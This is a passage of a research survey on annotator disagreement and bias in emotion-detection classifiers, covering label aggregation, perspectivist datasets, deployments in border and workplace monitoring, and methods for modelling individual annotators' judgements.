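The researchers therefore used enISEAR to check whether people have the same difficulty. Its annotators were wrong more often about men's event descriptions than about women's (27.8% against 23.6%, p = 0.001). That p-value assumes that the five answers about each text are independent, but they are not, because a confusing text will mislead several people. After a majority vote, with one label per text, the error rates were 23.4% for men's descriptions and 18.2% for women's (p = 0.047). This is weaker evidence, but it suggests that people also find the emotions in men's descriptions somewhat harder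 to identify. The comparison combines male and female annotators, so it cannot show whether men are better at reading other men's descriptions.

### Four possible causes

Unequal errors can enter a classifier at four points, and each would need a different experiment to isolate it.

| Possible cause | What an experiment would have to change |
|---|---|
| Who annotated | the annotators, with the same texts, merging rule and model |
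| How their labels were merged | the merging rule, with the same individual answers |
| Which texts were collected | the mix of writers in the training data |
| What the model learned earlier | the model's previous training, with the same emotion data |

Dorn and colleagues tested finished models that differ in all four respects, so their results show that errors are unequal across groups but not why. In the study of men's emotions, word lists, trained classifiers and language models all made more mistakes about men, so the annotators or merging rule of a single dataset are unlikely to be the cause. The enISEAR check suggests that the difficulty lies in the texts themselves or in how people read them. Neither study isolates the effect of majority voting.

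The experiments that change only the annotators concern offensiveness and fairness, not emotion. *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017) trained some classifiers on men's judgements of offensive comments and others on women's. Tested against women's labels, the two kinds of classifier found 42% and 43% of offensive comments. Against men's labels, they found 46% and 47%. The share found therefore changed by one percentage point with the training labels and by four with the test labels.

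*Whose Preferences?* (2024) describes a similar experiment with judgements of fairness. Classifiers trained on labels from annotators of different genders, races and ages differed significantly in accuracy, but the differences had no clear direction. The classifiers reproduced the judgements of women, White people and people over 38 better than those of other groups, possibly regardless of who had labelled the training data.

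Both experiments measure how well a classifier reproduces different annotators' opinions. An experiment on unequal emotion detection would also need to compare the classifier's errors across groups of writers. Matching annotators to writers might help only modestly, since in-group annotators in the study by Li and colleagues read writers' emotions only slightly better than others did.

The enISEAR figures are the closest thing to a test of how merging labels affects group differences on emotional text, because the same answers were counted in two ways. The majority vote reduced errors for both genders, but the gap between men and women grew from 4.2 to 5.2 percentage points. If half of the texts were by men, one point is about five texts, so the increase could easily be chance. These are also errors in the labels themselves, since nobody trained a classifier on the two versions.

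Majority voting may change such gaps, because it can add up a bias that annotators share instead of cancelling it. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on the gap after a majority vote. When the annotators in a small panel all give a label more readily to texts connected with one group, this limit grows with the square root of the number of annotators.

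An upper limit is not enough to predict what will happen in a particular dataset. In the invented example below, annotators answer independently and are more likely to mark anger in texts by group A than in equally angry texts by group B.

| Chance that one annotator marks anger | Gap with 1 annotator | With 3 | With 5 | With 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for A, 40% for B | 20 points | 30 | 37 | 47 |
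| 20% for A, 10% for B | 10 points | 8 | 5 | 2 |

When the two chances lie on either side of one half, the vote turns a moderate bias into a large one. When both are well below one half, the vote removes most of the anger labels and the absolute gap shrinks, but the relative gap grows. Texts by group A get the label 3.7 times as often with three annotators, compared with twice as often with one. Most emotions are rare in datasets such as GoEmotions, so the lower row may be more typical, but texts with insults or swearing could fall in the upper one. Singer and colleagues tested their correction method on data about toxicity, hate speech and reoffending, not emotion labels.

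Some experiments change only the merging rule, but they do not compare groups of writers. Pandya and colleagues found that the rule had large effects on how often a classifier reports sexism. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) used 6,902 recordings of Italian speakers acting out emotions, with five listeners for each. Models were trained on either the most popular answer or the full vote shares (soft labels). Both kinds of model ranked the right emotion first about equally often, but those trained on vote shares more closely matched how the listeners' votes were split. If this holds for text, soft labels alone may not help much when a classifier gets a group's emotions wrong and outputs only its top answer.

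A model may do badly on writers or speakers who were rare in its training data. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) reports a speech model that scored 44.8 for men and 28.6 for women on one test set, and 50.4 and 45.8 on another, using a measure based on recall. The researchers think the larger number of male speakers in the training set probably contributed. Training the same model on equal numbers of men and women would test this. This gap is the reverse of the one on TalkLife, so a company cannot assume that a bias found in text also applies to speech.

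Language models may acquire stereotypes from the text they are trained on before anyone gives them an emotion task. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests for such stereotypes by changing only the gender words in descriptions of people. For dialect, the closest test compares GPT-4o-mini and Latimer on the same tweets. Latimer's extra training lowered the ratio of false anger from 2.8 to 2.6 and of missed joy from 4.0 to 3.5. Dorn and colleagues regard this as evidence that inclusive training helps, but the changes are small and most of the disparity remained.

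The models in the AAVE and TalkLife studies are old, and the language models among them were small even for their time. The size of the gaps in the leading models of late 2026 is therefore an open question. But companies may well keep using older classifiers because they are cheap to run.

### Where emotion detection is in use

Dorn and colleagues mention hiring as a high-stakes use of emotion detection but cite no employer that scores applicants' writing for emotion. The use of emotion detection for monitoring is better documented.

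US Customs and Border Protection paid about $3.4 million between 2019 and 2022 for software from the Australian company Fivecast, according to figures in 404 Media's *The A.I. Surveillance Tool DHS Uses to Detect ‘Sentiment and Emotion’*. The software collects a person's social media posts and can chart their anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise over time. The agency said it used such technology to examine travellers it believed might threaten public safety, national security or lawful trade. It later told 404 Media that it did not use the software for vetting or for processing travel applications, although one of its documents lists "vetting capabilities" among the benefits. Neither article gives the software's error rates. If it mistakes friendly swearing for anger, as SpanEmo did, some people's charts will show anger they never expressed.

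In mental health, the clearest example concerns suicide risk, which is related to emotion but distinct from it. Crisis Text Line, an American charity that offers support by text message, uses a model to decide whom its counsellors should answer first. The charity's *Detecting Crisis* describes a message about an overdose in December 2017 that the model moved to the top of the queue and a counsellor answered within 20 seconds. Its *Embracing AI to Save Lives* reports that an improved version had an accuracy of 90.2%, with 52% fewer false alarms and 13% fewer misses.

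Developers trained this model on counsellors' judgements of which texters were at high risk. The enISEAR annotators found men's emotions harder to recognize. If counsellors have the same difficulty with men's distress, the model could learn to place some men too low in the queue. An overall accuracy figure would not reveal this, because it measures agreement with those same judgements.

Employers also analyse what their staff write to one another. Field's *How Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks are using AI* describes software from Aware that tracks sentiment in workplace messages. Delta confirmed that it used the software to follow trends in sentiment, while AstraZeneca said that it used another Aware product but not this one. In Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026), Benjamin Granger of Qualtrics, which sells similar tools, warns that listening to employees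 becomes monitoring when it is done in secret.

Aware's chief executive said that the sentiment tool does not name individuals but can compare groups. A client might learn, for example, that employees over 40 in one region dislike a new policy while everyone else likes it. Leaving out names gives individuals some protection but does not correct unequal errors. If the software misreads older employees' messages as negative more often than younger employees' messages, the policy will appear less popular with older employees even when both groups feel the same about it.

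## What do perspectivists propose instead of a single label?

Perspectivists think that different judgements of the same text can each be legitimate, and that researchers should keep them in the dataset and use them in both training and testing. They object to merging the judgements at all, so a fairer voting rule would not satisfy them.

### The argument

Cecilia Ovesdotter Alm argued in 2011 that subjective tasks neither have nor need a single "ground truth", the machine learning term for the label that researchers treat as correct. As Prabhakaran and colleagues summarize Alm's position, researchers should study how people interpret a text and should decide in each application how to account for differences in interpretation.

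Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty reached a similar view while working on a task that looks more factual, identifying relations between the things a text mentions. In 2013 they proposed treating annotators' disagreement as information, for example about how ambiguous a text is. In 2015 they listed seven "myths" about annotation, including that every text has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is bad. Valerio Basile and colleagues extended the idea to testing programs in 2021. A year later, Barbara Plank discussed what "human label variation" (differences between annotators that are not simply mistakes) means for data, training and testing.

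Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, turned these ideas into a research programme. The argument has four premises:

1. Careful annotators who understand the question still disagree about some texts.
2. For some of these texts, more than one answer is legitimate.
3. Merging deletes the less common answers, along with the record of who gave which.
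4. Researchers can merge separate answers whenever they like, but they cannot recover them from a merged label.

The conclusion is that researchers should collect several answers per text, store them separately, and use them to train and test programs.

Most of the dispute is about whether a text can have more than one legitimate answer. But even someone who thinks every text has one right answer can support publishing each annotator's answers, because they help to identify careless annotators. Training a program to reproduce minority answers only makes sense if some of those answers are sound. The case for publishing individual answers is therefore stronger than the case for using them all.

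The case for perspectivism also depends on whose emotion the annotators judge. It is strongest when they report their own feelings as readers and weakest when they judge the writer's feelings, because they can be wrong about what the writer felt.

Perspectivists also apply the argument beyond feelings. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes annotators who disagreed about whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". A clearer instruction would settle that case, so the example supports rewriting the question more than it supports keeping both answers.

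### Weak and strong perspectivism

Cabitza and colleagues distinguish two versions of the proposal. In weak perspectivism, researchers collect many judgements but may still merge them into one label, through a vote or a discussion among the annotators. In strong perspectivism, they keep the separate judgements and use them to train or test programs. The simplest method, which needs no new software, is to add a text to the training data once for each judgement. If three annotators call a text angry and two call it sad, it appears three times labelled as anger and twice as sadness.

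Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, define the weak version differently, as collecting and analyzing separate labels. Suppose a team asks five people to label each text, then keeps only the result of a vote. Cabitza and colleagues' definition would count the team as weakly perspectivist, but Frenda and colleagues' would not. Cabitza and colleagues' broader definition is less useful because it covers many of the datasets that perspectivists criticize.

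In *Modeling and Evaluation for Perspectivist NLP*, Basile describes the more radical proposal of never aggregating annotations. Even then, a system that must act on a text may have to choose one answer.

### Guidelines that invite opinions and guidelines that set a standard

Whether a disagreement is worth keeping depends partly on the instructions annotators were given. In 2022, Paul Röttger and colleagues distinguished descriptive guidelines, which encourage annotators to give their own judgement, from prescriptive guidelines, which ask them to apply a single standard whatever they personally think.

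A descriptive question about the invented comment "Thanks for nothing, Dave" would be "Does this seem angry to you?" A prescriptive rule might be "Mark anger whenever the writer blames someone, even as a joke." If two annotators answer the question differently, both answers are useful data, but if they disagree under the rule, either one of them has misapplied it or the rule is unclear, and the team should find out which.

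Röttger and colleagues do not rank the prescriptive and descriptive approaches. A company needs the prescriptive approach to enforce a written policy, while a researcher needs the descriptive one to study how people react. Frenda and colleagues place perspectivist annotation firmly in the descriptive category.

Many projects mix the two, as Fleisig and colleagues point out. In *BRIGHTER*, Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) gave annotators a definition of each emotion and a list of the feelings it includes. Anger, for example, includes annoyance and resentment. After a trial round, the researchers also explained to the Algerian Arabic annotators that bitterness or jealousy may involve both anger and sadness. Within these rules, annotators chose the labels themselves. If two of them disagree about whether a bitter sentence contains anger, they may have read it differently, or one may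 have forgotten the explanation.

### What a perspectivist dataset records

A dataset that keeps individual answers needs to identify each annotator by the same code across all texts. Without these codes, nobody can tell whether the person who saw anger in one comment also sees it in most others. The codes also show how many annotations each person made. Fleisig and colleagues recommend limiting that number, because otherwise a few prolific annotators can dominate a dataset.

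For yes-or-no questions, Cabitza and colleagues suggest at least 12 annotators per text, so that a statistically significant majority can emerge. If annotators in general were evenly split, a panel of five would still be unanimous about 6% of the time, so even a unanimous vote would not be significant at the usual 5% level. A panel of 12 would split 10 to 2 or more unevenly only about 4% of the time, which is below that threshold. Twelve annotators are enough to detect a lopsided opinion about one text, but far too few to compare several groups.

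Whom a team should recruit depends on its purpose. If it wants to know what the public thinks, a sample that matches the population is suitable, but that sample will contain few members of small groups. To compare groups, the team must recruit extra people from the small ones. Fleisig and colleagues advise researchers to consider in advance which differences are likely to matter for the task, such as the countries where people will use the program.

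Annotators also need ways to avoid a forced choice. Fleisig and colleagues recommend an "unsure/unclear" option. Cabitza and colleagues recommend a "none of these" label and a way to report that the list of labels is inadequate. A dataset should store these answers separately from "no emotion" and from blanks, to avoid false disagreements like those in the Hemingway data.

The stated purpose of the task can change the answers too. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged either whether outfits matched a description or whether they broke a dress code based on that description. People were less willing to report a violation than to report the features that constituted one. Annotators might hesitate to mark anger if they knew an employer would see the result. A dataset should therefore record what the researchers told annotators about its use.

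### Four levels of release

Prabhakaran and colleagues describe four options for how much information a team can publish. The table applies them to the invented comment from the first section, "My brother finally called. Three weeks late, but he called."

| What the team publishes | What users learn about the comment |
|---|---|
| One merged label | annoyance |
| Vote shares | annoyance 0.4; joy, relief, sadness and disappointment 0.2 each |
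| Each annotator's answers, under a code | annotator 4 chose both annoyance and sadness, and how annotator 4 labelled other comments |
| Answers plus details about the annotators | annotator 4 is, for example, a woman in her sixties |

Vote shares show which texts annotators disagreed about, but not how each annotator tends to label. If a dataset includes each annotator's answers, researchers can see these tendencies and combine the answers by any rule they choose. To compare age groups or genders, they also need that demographic information for each annotator.

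Prabhakaran and colleagues urge teams to publish each annotator's answers, preferably anonymously, and to add demographic details where they can do so responsibly. In an online manifesto, supporters of perspectivism also ask researchers not to release datasets with only merged labels. GoEmotions meets this request. According to Xu and Jurgens, only a few of the datasets that Frenda and colleagues surveyed include any information about the annotators.

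### Three emotion datasets

BRIGHTER covers far more languages than the other two datasets discussed here, which both contain readers' reactions to Polish customer reviews. *Personal Bias in Prediction of Emotions Elicited by Textual Opinions* (Miłkowski, Gruza and colleagues, 2021) used reviews in the original Polish, while *StudEmo* (Ngo, Candri and colleagues, 2022) used machine translations into English.

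| | BRIGHTER | Polish reviews | StudEmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | nearly 100,000 | about 7,000 | 5,182 |
| Annotators | 3 to 122 per language where reported | 8,853 | 25 |
| Answers per text | 2 to 30 | about 53 | 1 or 2 |
| Whose emotion | the writer's, as most people would perceive it | the reader's own | the reader's own |
| Annotator details described | fluency in the language | sex, age, native language, residence, education, marital status, employment, political beliefs, income | master's students from various countries, with no demographic breakdown |
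| Public release | individual answers | 100 texts, with answers and annotator details | individual answers |

**BRIGHTER** contains texts in 28 languages from social media, news, speeches, literature and other sources. Annotators rated each of six emotions from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong), and could mark several. Muhammad and colleagues recruited 122 English annotators on a crowdsourcing site. Such sites have few speakers of many other languages, so they recruited fluent speakers of those languages directly. At least 12 languages, including Igbo, Swahili, Swedish and Yoruba, had only three annotators each.

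An emotion counts as present if at least two annotators marked it and its average rating, including zeros, is above 0.5. With five annotators, this rule gives the following results for anger:

| Five ratings | Average | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | no anger |
| 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 | anger |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | anger |
| 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 | no anger |

Two people out of five can therefore outvote the other three, if at least one of the two sees more than slight anger. In the languages with three annotators per text, any two are enough. In Tatar, which has two per text, both must agree. So the same label reflects different amounts of support in different languages.

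Muhammad and colleagues also merged the strength ratings in ten languages. They write in the main text that they rounded the average up, but the formula in their appendix rounds it down, so an average of 1.6 could become 2 or 1. They published the individual answers, so other researchers can apply whichever rule they prefer.

BRIGHTER's stated aim is to record what most people think the writer may have felt. Merging annotators' answers into one label suits that aim better than it would suit recording personal reactions. The individual answers are still useful for measuring uncertainty, but they do not describe 28 cultures, because the paper gives no age, gender or ethnicity for the annotators and the texts differ between languages.

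The dataset of Polish reviews comes much closer to what perspectivists ask for. Researchers drew the 8,853 respondents from the Polish population and controlled the sample for the characteristics in the table. The reviews are mostly of medical services or hotels. Each review received about 53 sets of answers, and each person rated about 42 reviews on average. Respondents rated eight emotions and arousal on a scale from 0 to 4, and how positive or negative the feeling was on a scale from −3 to 3.

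With this design, researchers can compare groups on a single review and also learn something about each person's habits. But the data are under copyright, and the public sample contains only about 1.4% of the reviews, so outsiders cannot check conclusions that depend on the rest.

According to the summary of the StudEmo paper, 25 people annotated each review, but 25 is the total number of annotators. Of the 5,182 reviews, 2,901 (56%) have one annotator and 2,281 have two. Ngo and colleagues call the dataset "non-aggregated", but only the reviews with two annotators have labels that could be aggregated.

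The annotators were international students who rated their own reactions on scales similar to those in the Polish study. The average kappa was 0.26, ranging from 0.40 for anger to 0.08 for fear. Each student rated about 300 reviews, so the dataset can show how individuals differ in their general habits, but it provides little information about the range of reactions to any one review. It has no demographic breakdown, so it cannot be used to compare annotators by age, gender or culture.

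### What a fixed budget buys

GoEmotions contains 211,225 individual sets of answers, about 3.6 per comment. Suppose a team can pay for 210,000 sets and wants to know what share of people see anger in each text. The table shows the standard error, which is how far a typical measurement would be from the true share, when that share is 30%.

| Annotators for each text | Texts | Error in the share | Error in the difference between two groups |
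|---|---|---|---|
| 3, from one pool | 70,000 | 26 points | cannot compare |
| 12, from one pool | 17,500 | 13 points | cannot compare |
| 12 from each of 2 groups | 8,750 | 13 points per group | 19 points |
| 50 from each of 2 groups | 2,100 | 6 points per group | 9 points |
| 50 from each of 6 groups | 700 | 6 points per group | 9 points |

If 40% of older people and 20% of younger people see anger in a text, 12 annotators from each group will often be too few to detect the difference. Fifty from each will usually be enough, but the team can then label only 2,100 texts, which may be too few to train a classifier on many rare emotions. With 50 annotators from each of six groups, such as three age bands for each of two genders, the team can label only 700.

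The number of annotators also matters. In the invented age study described earlier, chance typically shifted the measured difference by 0.09 points with 100 people per group. With 20 per group, the typical shift would be about 0.19 points, however many texts they rated, because each person's habits would affect the result more.

A team can collect more answers for some texts than for others. With 210,000 sets of answers, it could collect 50 from each of two groups for 1,000 texts and use the remaining 110,000 for about 36,700 texts with three annotators each. The larger set of texts would provide variety for training, and the smaller one would show where the groups differ. This seems a better use of the money than a uniform design, unless the team has no interest in groups.

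Cabitza and colleagues list the need for many annotators among perspectivism's main drawbacks. Some of what perspectivists ask for costs almost nothing, such as keeping all five answers when a team has already paid five people to label each text. Comparing groups costs far more, because collecting 50 answers per comment from each of two groups, for 58,000 comments, would take about 27 times as many answers as GoEmotions has.

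This approach can also burden the annotators. In the design with 2,100 texts and two groups, each group must supply 105,000 sets of answers, which takes 350 people per group if nobody may label more than 300 texts. That may be a lot to ask of a small minority, and Fleisig and colleagues warn that it becomes an undue burden if the resulting program does not serve the group better.

### Noise treated as opinion

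Critics worry that if a dataset keeps every annotator's answer, careless answers will be mistaken for real differences of opinion. Cabitza and colleagues concede that some disagreements come from errors or inattention, and they list separating these from real differences as an open problem.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest checks that do not penalize annotators for disagreeing with the majority. Researchers can include a few texts with an obvious answer, show some texts twice, or set practice tasks before the main work. These checks should catch people who click at random, but are less likely to catch someone who labels the easy texts properly and rushes through the difficult ones.

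Where guidelines set clear rules, researchers can also look for answers that break them. A study of arguments in the BBC debate programme *Question Time*, published in *1st Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP* (edited by Abercrombie, Basile and colleagues, 2022), separated answers that violated the guidelines from disagreements caused by vague or ambiguous language. This would be harder for emotional reactions, because guidelines cannot specify what a reader should feel.

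*What Does Perspectivism Mean?* (Valette, 2024) criticizes perspectivism on ethical and methodological grounds. Valette treats annotation as managed labour, part of the wider automation of work, and questions how perspectivists use the concept of truth. Xu and Jurgens cite this paper to support a practical concern that detailed labelling schemes may inflate disagreement when poor working conditions make people less consistent.

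StudEmo shows why disagreement between annotators can be hard to interpret. Its annotators received no pay, and their teachers graded them on the number of annotations they completed, which rewards speed. They agreed very little on fear, perhaps because they reacted differently to the reviews, because they hurried, or because strong fear was rare in the reviews. The paper reports no repeat ratings, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

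In their 2026 survey, Xu and Jurgens accept much of this criticism. They list fatigue, unclear instructions and task design as causes of disagreement alongside annotators' identities, and separate systematic from random variation. They also find that researchers building models have paid too little attention to causes in the text and the task. Their answer to the objection is sensible, but a list of causes is not enough to determine which one produced a particular label.

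### Can a label still be wrong?

Another objection is that perspectivism leads to relativism. If every judgement is legitimate, no label can be wrong, and there is no reason to prefer a thoughtful annotator to a careless one.

Fleisig and colleagues reply that tasks have limits on acceptable disagreement. A painting of a bird can reasonably be labeled "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". Emotion labels have similar limits. "I got the job!" could express joy, relief or pride, and an annotator who marks disgust has probably made a mistake unless the context suggests otherwise.

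Somebody must set these limits, which could exclude an unusual but well-informed reading. Fleisig and colleagues point out that researchers often confuse two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose answers are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced.

Fleisig and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the limits openly. A written limit is still the researchers' judgement, but other people can read it and argue against it, which is much harder with a standard that emerges from thousands of votes. This answers the charge of relativism reasonably well. It also means perspectivists need some prescriptive rules, even when they invite personal opinions.

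### Groups reduced to checkboxes

Recording age, gender and ethnicity can suggest that everybody in a category thinks alike. This is a serious objection, given the evidence that these details predict little, and Fleisig and colleagues largely agree with it. They recommend collecting information related to the task. For hate speech, people's use of social media and their opinions about online toxicity help predict their labels. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did.

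Some differences between annotators do not fit standard demographic categories. Fleisig and colleagues mention Venezuelan workers whose image labels looked like errors to English speakers because some Spanish words cover slightly different sets of objects from their English translations. Translating a list of emotion labels could cause the same problem.

Fleisig and colleagues also defend demographic recruitment by arguing that people from different backgrounds deserve a hearing even if they often agree. This argument is about representation, so it isn't refuted even if demographics predict annotators' labels poorly. Critics also have a reason to want demographic details, because researchers need them to show that a supposed group difference is small.

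### Privacy

The more a dataset records about annotators, the easier it is to identify them, even without their names. Suppose a dataset like the Polish one listed 2 sexes, 6 age bands, 3 levels of education, 4 marital statuses, 4 employment statuses and 5 income bands. That makes 2,880 possible combinations, an average of about three respondents per combination. Adding Poland's 16 provinces raises the number to 46,080, more than five times the number of respondents. Many respondents would then be the only person with their combination.

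To identify someone from a unique profile, an outsider would also need to know that the person took part, or have another source to match the profile against. That may be easy in a small pool. Classmates of the StudEmo annotators could probably recognize somebody from an age and a country. Muhammad and colleagues thank several BRIGHTER annotators by name and mention one who wished to stay anonymous. A team that published ages and genders beside the answers of so few people could reveal the identity of someone who made that choice.

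The answers themselves can be sensitive, since they may show how a person reacts to a medical review. The Polish study records them alongside that person's income and political beliefs.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest collecting less data, using technical methods that protect privacy, and letting communities keep control of their own data. Teams can also use broad categories, or publish each group's vote shares instead of individual profiles. All of these involve some loss. Vote shares hide how individual annotators label, and merging small groups into "other" removes the minorities that perspectivists most want to include. Controlled access for researchers seems the best compromise for detailed profiles, although it makes results harder for the public to check.

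### People who were never asked

Small annotator pools limit what perspectivism can achieve. Fleisig and colleagues note that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a large crowdsourcing site, are disproportionately White and young. They propose recruiting more annotators and doing so more deliberately, but acknowledge that researchers are under pressure to collect data quickly.

The Polish study shows that a team can recruit thousands of people from across a country. This is harder for languages with few speakers on crowdsourcing sites, and keeping individual answers does not make up for having few annotators. The same three people labelled all 4,989 Yoruba texts in BRIGHTER. If they agreed on a reading that most Yoruba speakers would reject, nobody could tell from their individual answers.

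## How are models trained on individual judgements?

A team that has kept each annotator's answers can use them to train a classifier in several ways. The simplest is to train it to predict what share of people would see an emotion in a text, while the most personalized methods train it to predict how a particular person would answer.

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the labels. In a conventional classifier, the loss compares each prediction with one merged label. The methods below differ in which labels they use to compute the loss and in how many weights are specific to a single annotator.

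### Soft labels

The invented comment about the brother's late phone call has a soft label of 0.4 for annoyance. If a model gives annoyance a probability of q, its cross-entropy loss for that emotion is

loss = −[0.4 × ln q + 0.6 × ln(1 − q)]

| Model's probability of annoyance | Loss with soft label 0.4 | Loss with hard label "annoyance" | Loss with hard label "no annoyance" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
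| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 1.42 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

The loss is lowest with the soft label when the model predicts a probability of 0.4, but with either hard label it keeps falling as the model approaches certainty in that label, even though the annotators were divided.

Averaging the ordinary loss over five copies of the comment, two labelled "annoyance" and three "no annoyance", gives the same formula. Repeating a text once for each judgement, a simple method that Cabitza and colleagues describe, is therefore equivalent to soft-label training, except that texts with more annotators get more weight.

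In 2025, Sanghani and colleagues used soft-label cross-entropy to train models on irony, sarcasm and natural language inference. Xu and Jurgens describe a 2021 model by Tommaso Fornaciari and colleagues that combines soft and hard labels by predicting both the vote shares and the merged label, which makes it less overconfident about ambiguous texts.

A soft-label model makes the same prediction for every reader. It may estimate that 40% of readers will see annoyance in a comment, but it cannot predict which ones will.

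### One model per annotator

The most direct way to model individual judgements is to train a separate model on each annotator's labels. In 2021, Davani and colleagues compared this approach with designs that need less computation, and later researchers have often built on their study.

One study trained a separate model for each of the 18 annotators of the Gab hate speech data. The majority vote of these models had an F1 score of 0.535 against the majority labels, lower than the 0.573 of a single model trained on those labels. Each annotator's model was trained only on the posts that annotator had labelled, and some annotators had labelled far fewer than others. Training all 18 models took 158 minutes, compared with about 20 for the single model.

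### A shared encoder with one output per annotator

Most of what a model has to learn, such as what the words mean, is the same for every annotator. Davani and colleagues therefore used one shared encoder, the part of the model that turns a text into numbers, and added a small output layer for each annotator. They call this the multi-task design.

Their encoder, BERT-base, represents each text as 768 numbers. An annotator's output layer turns these into a "yes" or "no", which takes only 1,538 weights. The loss adds up the errors for everyone who labelled the text:

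loss = sum over texts, and over the annotators who labelled each text, of cross-entropy(annotator's label, annotator's output)

The loss for each text includes only the annotators who labelled it. All the labels help to train the encoder, but only an annotator's own labels train that person's output layer. On the Gab posts, training took 22 minutes, and the model predicted individual answers better than the separate models did, with an F1 score of 0.632 against 0.609.

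Davani and colleagues also tried a "multi-label" version, in which a single layer produces one probability for each annotator. For yes-or-no questions, the two versions can represent the same predictions, so training details probably explain why the multi-label version did worse on the Gab majority labels (0.569 against 0.595).

For GoEmotions, they tested only the multi-task design, first with all 82 annotators and then with the 53 who had each supplied more than 1,000 training labels. The table gives F1 scores against the majority labels.

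| Emotion | 82 annotators: majority-label model | 82 annotators: multi-task | 53 annotators: majority-label model | 53 annotators: multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.404 | 0.390 | 0.420 | 0.428 |
| Disgust | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.377 | 0.358 |
| Fear | 0.590 | 0.550 | 0.577 | 0.586 |
| Joy | 0.478 | 0.495 | 0.475 | 0.463 |
| Sadness | 0.492 | 0.504 | 0.476 | 0.480 |
| Surprise | 0.410 | 0.390 | 0.394 | 0.402 |
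| Average | 0.460 | 0.452 | 0.453 | 0.453 |

With all 82 annotators, the multi-task model did better only for joy and sadness. With only the 53 most active, it fell behind on joy but did better for four of the six emotions, by less than 0.01 each, and the two models had the same average score. Scores also varied between training runs, often by more than the difference between the models. The experiment gives no good reason to expect this design to predict majority labels better.

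### Rare emotions and annotators with few labels

Annotators marked fear in only 1.6% of comments on average, so someone who labelled 90 comments has a 23% chance of never marking it. If that happens, the annotator's output layer has no example of fear to learn from, and the easiest way to reduce its loss is to predict "no" every time.

Such an output also counts as a "no" vote on every new comment. In the most extreme case, all 29 annotators with fewer than 1,000 labels would have such outputs, and 41 of the other 53 outputs would have to predict fear just to reach half of the votes.

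The scoring can also penalise an accurate model. Three to five people decided each GoEmotions label, but the model predicts it by a vote among all its simulated annotators, because its input does not include who labelled each comment. A panel that small will sometimes label a comment "anger" when only a fifth of the pool would see anger in it. An accurate simulation of the whole pool would not give that label, so it would be marked wrong on those comments.

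The multi-task model was better than a conventional classifier at estimating disagreement among annotators. Davani and colleagues measured how evenly the model's outputs were split between "yes" and "no", and compared this with the split among the real annotators. The model's split matched the annotators' more closely than two standard measures of a conventional classifier's uncertainty did for all six emotions, except joy when they used all 82 annotators. A developer could use these estimates to send disputed texts to a person.

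But that purpose may not require separate outputs. On the Gab posts, a model trained to predict only the amount of disagreement did about as well as the multi-task model.

### Annotators as vectors

If an annotator has labelled only 30 texts, 1,538 weights are too many to learn reliably. A method that needs fewer weights per annotator represents each one as a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding. The model combines this embedding with its representation of the text. All annotators share one output layer, and training adjusts the embeddings along with the rest of the model.

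*You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used two kinds of vector. An annotator embedding belongs to one person and can take any values that improve the predictions. An annotation embedding averages the vectors for the labels a person has chosen. If someone labels 70% of texts neutral and 30% positive, their annotation embedding is 0.7 times the "neutral" vector plus 0.3 times the "positive" one. It therefore records how often that person uses each label, but not for which texts.

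The model multiplies each embedding by a weight that depends on the text, so an annotator's habits can matter more for some texts than for others:

input = text + weight₁ × annotator embedding + weight₂ × annotation embedding

Training uses the usual cross-entropy loss and treats each annotator's answer as a separate example. Deng and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets, including GoEmotions reduced to four labels. The table shows how often BERT-base correctly predicted an individual GoEmotions annotator's label.

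| What the model received | Annotators in the training data | New annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 63.0% | 62.9% |
| Text and the annotator's identification number, as plain text | 60.9% | 61.0% |
| Text and annotation embedding | 68.5% | 61.3% |
| Text and annotator embedding | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Text and both embeddings | 69.9% | 62.0% |

For familiar annotators, the annotator embedding raised accuracy by seven percentage points. The annotation embedding, which reflects only how often a person uses each label, produced almost four fifths of that gain. This share ranged from about half to four fifths across the six language models in the study. Much of the improvement may therefore come from general labelling habits, like those Öhman and colleagues found in the same dataset, and less from how a person interprets particular comments.

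Adding annotators' identification numbers as plain text made the predictions worse. In the later experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues, however, these numbers helped Llama 3, a much larger model, predict the answers of annotators who were in its training data.

Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, designed a similar method, AART, for datasets in which many people label only a few texts. It adds the annotator's vector directly to the text's vector. Its loss has three parts:

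loss = prediction error + λ × length of the annotators' vectors + α × contrastive loss

The second part keeps an annotator's vector short unless their labels support a longer one, so the prediction for an annotator who gave few labels stays close to the shared prediction. The contrastive loss compares annotators of the same text, moving their vectors closer together if they chose the same label and further apart if they did not. The weights λ and α set how much these two parts count.

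Mokhberian and colleagues tested AART on offensiveness, irony and toxicity, but not on emotion. The table gives macro-F1 for predicting individual answers, averaged so that every annotator counts equally.

| Task | Annotators | Majority-label model | Multi-task | AART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 819 | 0.668 | 0.619 | 0.697 |
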